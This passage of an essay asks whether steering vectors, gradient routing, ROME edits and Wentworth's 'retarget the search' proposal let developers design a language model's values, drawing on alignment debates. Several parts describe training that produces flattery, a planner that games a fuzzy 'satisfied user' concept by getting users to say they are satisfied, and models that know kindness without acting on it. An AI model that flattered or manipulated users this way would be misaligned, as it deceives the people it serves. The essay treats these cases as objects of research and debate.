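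Developers can partly predict the effects of preventative steering. Before training, Grant and colleagues measured whether adding a vector turned the gradient against a trait. They used this to predict correctly that an evil vector would protect against sycophancy, but a sycophancy vector would not protect against evil. A strong shift in the gradient doesn't guarantee strong protection, though. The gradient shifted strongly against hallucination, yet the hallucination rating fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. The ratings also cover only written answers to 20 questions per trait.

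### Choosing where training stores something

Gradient routing gives the developer control over a different part of training. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, use masks to determine which examples may change which parts of a network. In its simplest form, the update becomes

new weight = old weight − step size × mask × gradient

with a mask of 1 where an example may change a weight and 0 where it may not. The developer decides in advance where something will go, and gradient descent works out how to represent it there.

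Researchers trained a language model of 303 million weights so that learning to predict the word "California" could affect only one number of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that number was also associated with Oregon, Sacramento and other related words that they hadn't restricted in this way. Adding to it made the model write about California. An ordinary steering vector needs thousands of numbers, and the developer has to discover their meaning after training.

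In another experiment, more relevant to values, Cloud and colleagues used rewards to train a network to move to two kinds of square on a grid, called diamonds and ghosts, and routed the learning so that a separate module handled each. When they switched off the ghost module, the network headed for diamonds. This worked even when only 1 percent of the training data had labels. This resembles editing the goal in the maze, except that the researchers had arranged beforehand which module would handle each goal.

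In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version that makes knowledge easier to remove. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia, reserving some neurons and attention heads for biology. Articles labeled as biology could change only the reserved parts. For some clearly unrelated articles, they switched those parts off so that the model learned to work without them. Articles with uncertain labels could change any of the weights. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

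Shilov and colleagues had to train the model on 92 million tokens of biology text to restore its earlier performance on biology. After RMU, a method that removes knowledge from a finished model, 13 million tokens were enough. Their method needed 6 percent more computation to reach the same general performance. In smaller models, less of the targeted knowledge leaked into other parts as size increased, but the largest had only 64 million weights.

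Routing a value would be harder, because the masks depend on labels for the training examples. A developer can easily label an article about cells as biology, but when a reply praises a user's good essay, she can't tell whether training on it will strengthen helpfulness or flattery. She would need examples in which the two conflict, and with enough of those she could also train the model in the ordinary way.

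### The trace that narrow training leaves

Training can also unintentionally produce something much like a steering vector. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as giving risky financial advice or believing false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts. At each of the first five token positions, they subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences across the texts.

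The resulting vectors revealed what the training had been about. When the researchers added them to the fine-tuned models, the models wrote text like their training data, even in reply to unrelated requests. One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. With its vector added, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with something about a "cozy cat coffee".

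Minder and colleagues then gave the results to an AI agent that had to guess the purpose of the training. It identified the broad purpose in 91 percent of the models after asking each at most five questions. An agent that could only talk to the models did so in 39 percent, with 50 questions. The direction also affects how the models work. When the researchers replaced the activation along it with the original model's, all three models they tested got worse at predicting their training data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text.

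So narrow training and steering can change a model's internals in partly similar ways, both close to a constant push in one direction. But broad training as a chat assistant left little or no trace of this kind. Mixing in one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to expect the same subject everywhere. A vector that makes a model write about cats may therefore have less to do with a preference for cats than with expecting the subject to come up.

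### Whether a sharp line remains

Editing and training can produce changes of the same form. Xu and colleagues, whose formula covers both weight edits and steering, made some of their steering vectors by subtracting averages and others by gradient descent, and both kinds go in the same place in the network. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) notes that a change to activations can count as a LoRA update restricted to a single direction. Someone who saw only the finished network might not be able to tell whether a developer had computed the change or trained it.

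How a change was made is more informative, but the amount of selection involved is a matter of degree. A mean-difference vector involves almost no selection on the edited model's behaviour if the developer chose its layer and strength in advance. Choosing among 320 combinations adds at most 8.3 bits of selection. ROME fits a whole vector to one answer, and training a steering vector fits all its numbers to many examples. Preventative steering and gradient routing are training methods, but the developer has to decide more about the model's internals in advance than in a search for the best layer.

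Edits that take very little selection differ greatly from edits that take a lot, even though there are edits at every level in between. A developer who presents a vector meant to make a model thrifty should therefore report how many candidate vectors she tried, and whether the test she used to choose one had the model book hotels or only answer questions about them.

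## What the edits show about the contrast between design and selection

Some people take direct edits as proof that developers can design a model's values. Others reply that an edit only redirects what training has already built. Both sides accept most of the experimental results but disagree about what follows from them, so their arguments are easier to judge with the premises written out.

### Access to the internals

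In their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope compare developers to parents. Parents can set an example, reward and punish, but they can't reach into a child's brain. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes them describing this as "poking and prodding" at the brain from the outside. A developer can read and change every number in a model. She can also reset it after each experiment and repeat the test exactly, which no psychologist can do with a person. Applied to values, the argument would be:

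1. Developers can read and change everything inside a model, and test the result as often as they like.
2. With that access, they can find changes that give the model the dispositions they want.
3. Giving a model a disposition on purpose, by changing its internals, is designing it.
4. Therefore, developers can design a model's values.

Although Byrnes is much more pessimistic about AI than Belrose and Pope, he accepts that developers have this access. But he doubts how much it explains. He thinks it might take decades to find a satisfying reason why a model reliably answers "apple" and not "banana" to some prompt, whereas an aircraft's designers could soon work out why it pitches left in thin air. He also notes that an AI that keeps learning on the job is no longer quite the AI that developers tested, even if it has only read the day's news. Belrose replies that developers can include such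 learning in their experiments. They can, but they would then have to anticipate what the AI might learn as well as what people might ask it.

Whether access to a model's internals lets developers find the right changes depends on how they search. Soares (2023), in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, objects that having the weights is very different from understanding them. A co-author of that essay, evidently Pope, replies that Soares has missed the point. He says the essay calls AIs "white boxes" because gradient descent can adjust their internals directly, which gives developers better control than working from outside, even if they have no idea how the system works.

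That answer makes the second premise more plausible and the third less so. A developer who finds a change by computing what improves the model's behaviour is selecting, and she may select the wrong disposition. In the comments on Byrnes's post, Sam Marks gives the example of a model that earns a reward whenever a person presses a thumbs-up button. If people press it only when they are happy, a model that favours happy people earns the same reward in training as one that favours pressed buttons. This doesn't refute Belrose and Pope, because their essay is about control, which doesn't require design.

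The edits that do come from understanding, such as the hand-written modules for arithmetic and the network for Breakout, have nothing to do with values. This roughly fits Soares's prediction that research on AI internals would probably show people how to make AIs more capable before it showed them how to align AIs with what people want. But arithmetic is also easier to specify and check than honesty, and that may be the whole explanation.

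### Turning a dial that someone else built

The opposing argument starts from where a steering vector gets its effect:

1. Training formed the pattern that an honesty vector strengthens, and it also set the later layers that respond to that pattern.
2. Someone who strengthens a thing without having made it, or having chosen what it is connected to, has not designed it.
3. Therefore, a developer who steers a model towards honesty has redirected what selection built, and has not designed a value.

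A critic in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* sets an even stricter standard, which no edit to an existing language model could meet. He would want people to build a superintelligence by hand, without gradient descent, and to understand all its inner workings.

The first premise is well supported for steering, since vectors for anger had little effect on a model until about two thirds of the way through its training. It also holds for rewritten facts. When researchers edited a model to move Pierre Curie from physics to medicine, the model credited him with a vaccine they hadn't chosen. The premise is much weaker for the hand-written modules, which rely on training for little beyond the way a model represents words and their positions.

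The second premise combines two complaints that don't always go together. A listener who turns up a radio's volume hasn't designed the radio. A technician who connects the volume knob to a different speaker has designed that connection, provided she knew what it would do, even though she made neither the knob nor the speaker. Steering is often more like turning an unlabelled knob and finding that it raises the volume but also dims the lights. When Clark tuned an adapter for honesty, for example, answers to arithmetic questions changed too.

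The argument is right about most steering, mainly because developers don't know what the internal feature they adjust is connected to. It matters less that training created the feature.

### Found materials and genetic engineering

Defenders of edits can point out that engineers never make everything they use. Bridge builders did not invent the properties of iron, and genetic engineers did not design the cell, yet people rightly call their products designed. An edit that uses trained representations can therefore still be design.

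This seems correct, and it rules out the strictest version of the previous argument, but it only removes an objection. Developers have nothing for an honesty vector like the load tables a bridge engineer can check before ordering a steel beam.

Goodfire compares moving from ordinary training to its own approach with moving from selective breeding to genetic engineering. It expects its approach to be more precise and efficient, and to produce results that ordinary training could hardly achieve. This is a forecast of what Goodfire hopes to do during training, not a finding about finished models. The comparison is still useful for understanding edits, because genetic engineering works much better for some traits than for others.

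Bacteria make human insulin because engineers gave them the human gene for it. The engineers borrowed almost everything, including the machinery that reads the gene, but they knew which protein the gene specified and could foresee the result. A dog's temperament depends on its upbringing and on many genes with small effects, so engineers have no single gene for calmness to insert. The multiplication modules resemble the insulin gene. Values look more like temperament on present evidence, since even the small maze network's goal seemed to be spread over several circuits. That assessment would change if researchers found a compact mechanism for honesty.

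Goodfire also compares a model after its initial training on text to a block of marble, which further training sculpts. A sculptor designs a statue without making the stone. Unlike marble, though, a language model may already contain finished figures. *The persona selection model*, an essay on AI assistants, describes language models as actors or authors that can simulate a vast range of characters, including the assistant. If this is right, a developer who strengthens honesty may bring forward an honest character who also has many other traits. That could help explain why narrow changes sometimes alter a model's behaviour so broadly. It would also mean that the developer is selecting an existing character for one trait more than designing a new one.

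### Degrees of design

Direct edits lie between accepting any program that gives the right outputs and writing the whole program by hand. Each kind of edit does well on some of the four questions and badly on others, so a single score for "how designed" an edit is would hide these differences.

| Edit | What the developer specifies | What she can foresee | Where the effect holds | What comes from training |
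|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector for a trait | The trait, through examples | The average effect | Unevenly, with reversals on some questions | Nearly everything |
| ROME edit of a moral judgement | One answer about one action | That answer, but few of its consequences | Some rewordings, seldom a new description of the action | The target output and the consequences |
| Weight arithmetic for refusal | The behaviour, through examples | Very little about the mechanism | Direct requests of the same kind | The whole change |
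| Hand-written addition module | A complete algorithm | Nearly everything, including some failures | Much longer numbers, but one question format | How the model represents words and positions |

The addition module rates best on most of the questions, but it is the only edit in the table unrelated to values. The steering vector comes closest to a value, and it rates among the weakest on some questions. To claim that she had designed a model's honesty, a developer would need to know as much about her edit as the agent knew about addition, and the edit would have to work in far more than one format.

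If design is a matter of degree, calling an edit "designed" is arbitrary in borderline cases, but many cases aren't borderline. One practical test is whether the maker can predict a situation in which the edit will fail before anyone has seen it fail there, as the agent did with long runs of carries in addition.

### Retargeting the search

An edit proposed by John Wentworth would be much closer to designing a value than any of these, if it worked. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), he supposes that a capable AI contains a general-purpose search, a process that accepts any goal and looks for plans that would achieve it. The developer would then

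1. find the AI's internal concept of what she wants it to pursue, such as the user's intention;
2. find the search process;
3. rewire the search, or change its input, so that it pursues that concept.

The designer would have specified the goal itself rather than examples of good behaviour. She would also know why the edit should work in new situations, because the search would work out what the goal required in each one. Only her dependence on training would be unchanged, since training would have built both the concept and the search.

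The developer would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth says the plain version isn't robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also guesses that an AI is more likely to have a usable concept of a user's intention than of human values. The developer might have to repeat the edit throughout training, before a half-formed search could settle on another goal.

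The proposal makes two assumptions. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that the world lends itself to certain concepts, so an AI will form many of the same ones people do. The other is that the AI has a search process separate enough from its goal that someone could replace the goal with a different one.

A commenter on Wentworth's post doubts the second assumption. An AI can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans if it can perform only 10<sup>15</sup> operations. It may well generate ten plans and choose the best, in which case the plans it generates already determine much of what it favours. Suppose training has made a travel-planning model favour comfort, and it generates plans with the first three hotels in this table but never the fourth.

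| Hotel | Comfort | Price | Does the model think of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand | 9 | $400 | Yes |
| Palace | 8 | $350 | Yes |
| Riverside | 7 | $300 | Yes |
| Station Inn | 5 | $90 | No |

Before the edit, the model books the Grand. After a developer retargets its search to the lowest price, it books the Riverside for 300 dollars. But the search still chooses among options supplied by habits that formed under the old goal.

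Wentworth replies that a good search can produce its own shortcuts for a new goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance, ignoring walls, is a rough guide to any destination. Another commenter answers that the chess program Stockfish uses shortcuts that estimate whether a move is likely to win the game, which would be of little use if the goal were to have as many pawns as possible. Specialised shortcuts also save so much computation that training probably favours them.

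The developer must also decide what exactly to retarget. Wentworth argues that people must have a retargetable search, because an office manager can find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and then arrange to ship books abroad by Christmas. A chatbot can also plan a fundraiser or a birthday party on request, but whatever determines which requests it accepts and what it will do to fulfil them is closer to its values than the planning is. Wentworth proposes retargeting only the outermost search, which sets the overall goal and can call further searches for smaller problems. The doubtful commenter accepts that a trained system could have this structure, but expects real ones to rely on search much less.

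The editing experiments give this assumption limited support. In the maze network and in Claude's rhymes, an edit changed something like a target, and the model found a way to reach it. But the maze network was harder to redirect to squares far from its usual route, which a fully retargetable search would not explain, and a rhyme is a much smaller goal than honesty. Neither experiment found a general-purpose search that could pursue any goal.

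The assumption about concepts has more evidence, since steering vectors often transfer between models. However, very different vectors can have similar effects on the same behaviour, so it's unclear which one a developer should give the search as its goal. *The pointer resolution problem* raises the related worry that a model's concepts of the things people care about could exist but be very fuzzy. A search can exploit a fuzzy concept. If the concept of a satisfied user also covers users who merely say they are satisfied, a capable planner may find it easier to get users to say so than to satisfy them.

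### Training as selective breeding

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection to support their thesis that AIs are grown, not crafted. Natural selection shaped people to spread their genes, yet people invented contraception. A common reply is that training is more like selective breeding. A commenter on *Grounding value learning in evolutionary psychology* makes this comparison and considers it good news.

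The reply is that breeders, like AI developers, choose both the animals' surroundings and the standard for success. A sheepdog's owner cares whether it herds sheep and is gentle with children, and wouldn't fault it for failing to have as many puppies as possible. On this view, it is just as misguided to fault a model for not pursuing its reward in every imaginable situation, because training selected its behaviour only in the situations that developers chose.

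Gradient descent also has advantages over breeding. It doesn't have to wait for lucky mutations, and it works on a network that can contain the relevant concepts. Yudkowsky and Soares say humans like junk food because our ancestors had to eat before they could understand nutrition, so natural selection made them like sweet things. A language model, by contrast, has learned a good deal about nutrition, and about helpfulness, before developers start training it as an assistant. Training could in principle attach its behaviour to the concept of helpfulness itself instead of a crude substitute.

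But chatbots learned to flatter anyway. People who favour the breeding comparison can fairly say that developers selected for this, because users and raters liked flattery. But that is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's own account. The two sides differ mostly on how easily developers can choose training that separates a drive to flatter from a wish to help. Breeding also doesn't show how an AI smarter than its developers would behave, because breeders never worked with animals smarter than people.

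The comparison with breeding may therefore be a reason to expect better results from training, but it doesn't show that training is a form of design, because breeding for one trait can have unexpected effects that the breeder doesn't understand. Byrnes imagines someone who breeds a cabbage to need less water and finds that its stalks are a strange colour, and explaining that colour might take decades of research.

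### Whether kindness needs social selection

If developers could design values, they might be able to give a model kindness without the history that gave it to people. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, Yudkowsky and Soares trace friendship to our ancestors' need for allies in a tribe. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* adds a reason why natural selection made some of that friendship genuine. A small genome had to specify a whole brain, which left no room for a complete guide to when lying is useful. The simplest way to produce creatures that seemed like good friends was therefore to make them genuinely good friends.

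Gradient descent has far more room to store separate patterns for conversation, so a model can learn to sound friendly in each situation without any underlying friendliness. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training AIs in an imitation tribe would help much, since other social animals turned out quite unlike people. Lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

These are good reasons not to expect training to produce kindness automatically, but they don't show that kindness requires social selection. Engineers designed aircraft wings without the natural selection that produced birds' wings. Similarly, if a developer knew which structure in the human brain makes people care about one another, she could try to build an equivalent into a model without recreating the social conditions in which it evolved.

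Byrnes studies this structure. He thinks the part of our innate drives that involves compassion might amount to hundreds of lines of pseudocode (an informal outline of a program), but nobody knows what those lines are. He finds it almost as absurd to say that parents shape children into kind adults as to say that they shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, he says the brain has a reward function with dozens of innate drives, and he connects our social instincts to one he calls Approval Reward.

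If Byrnes is right, parents succeed with crude methods because most children are born with drives that make those methods work. A developer can't assume that a model has those drives, so Belrose and Pope's comparison with parents is less encouraging than it looks. Kaj Sotala, commenting on Byrnes's post, suggests that simple drives might be fairly easy to reproduce for someone who can experiment on an AI and look inside it. But even a faithful copy might behave differently in an AI, since human drives evolved to work in ordinary human lives, as another commenter, Seth Herd, points out. Marks suspects that people come to value cooperation partly because they live among others about as capable as themselves. If so, AIs that dealt mostly with other AIs might end up caring about each other and not about us.

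None of the edits in the experiments reproduces such a drive. Developers instead use a concept of kindness that the model learned from text written by people, who had the evolutionary history that the model lacks. The edit doesn't repeat social selection, but it still depends on the selection that shaped those people. The learned concept may nevertheless be good enough.

The commenter who compared training to breeding warns that human values include ambition and a desire to dominate as well as kindness, so copying all of them into an AI would not make it safe. An edit could be more selective, but only to the extent that the model represents kindness separately from the traits that accompany it in people.

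### Having the concept without being moved by it

A model that predicts what kind people write needs a concept of kindness, but that concept may have little influence on what the model favours. Similarly, a swindler who befriends lonely people has to know what a kind person would say and when it would sound false. *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?* makes a similar point with an actress who can become very good at predicting all the drunks in a bar while staying sober.

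A small calculation shows why strengthening the concept may not help. Suppose that a model has found a wallet and gives each option the score

score = a × kindness + personal gain

where a is how much kindness counts. Returning the wallet has a kindness of 3 and a gain of 0. Keeping it has a kindness of 0 and a gain of 5.

| Change to the model | Return the wallet | Keep the wallet | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
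| None, a = 1 | 3 | 5 | Keep |
| Add 4 to the kindness of both options | 7 | 9 | Keep |
| Raise a to 2 | 6 | 5 | Return |

Adding the same amount of kindness everywhere makes the model represent both options as kinder but leaves its choice unchanged. To change the choice, the developer has to change *a*, which is part of the weights, not the concept. Real networks aren't this tidy, and a vector made from examples of altruistic choices may also push the model directly towards such choices. The altruism vector did make a model more generous in the Dictator game. But Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detects truthfulness can steer rather poorly, as one would expect if recognising a property and acting on it are partly separate.

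Soares gives a more elaborate example of a hypothetical AI that has learned to think like the mathematician John von Neumann. It might use his way of thinking to notice that it isn't human, ask what its own motives are and compare them with those of the people who built it. This way of thinking could then lead the AI to conclusions von Neumann would never have reached, because its motives would differ from his.

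The actress example has a limit, because a value, as defined here, doesn't require feeling. An actress who played a generous woman day and night, and gave away her own savings because the part called for it, would have the disposition that matters. *The persona selection model* gives a reason to think this is possible for chatbots. It reports that AI assistants often seem to show emotions, such as frustration with a difficult task, that nobody explicitly trained them to have. But the performance might stop when something outside the play became important, as it would for most actors if a fire alarm rang.

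In his reply to Soares, Pope denies confusing a model that knows what people want with one that cares. He claims that human values are easy for a model to learn and easy for training to connect to its decisions, so an AI would become aligned with those values before it became capable of destroying civilisation. If he is right, a developer who used a model's existing concept of kindness would often find it already connected to what the model does. The altruism vector is a little evidence for such a connection. To find out how strong the connection is, researchers would have to give a steered model a task that doesn't mention kindness and in which it has something to lose by being kind.
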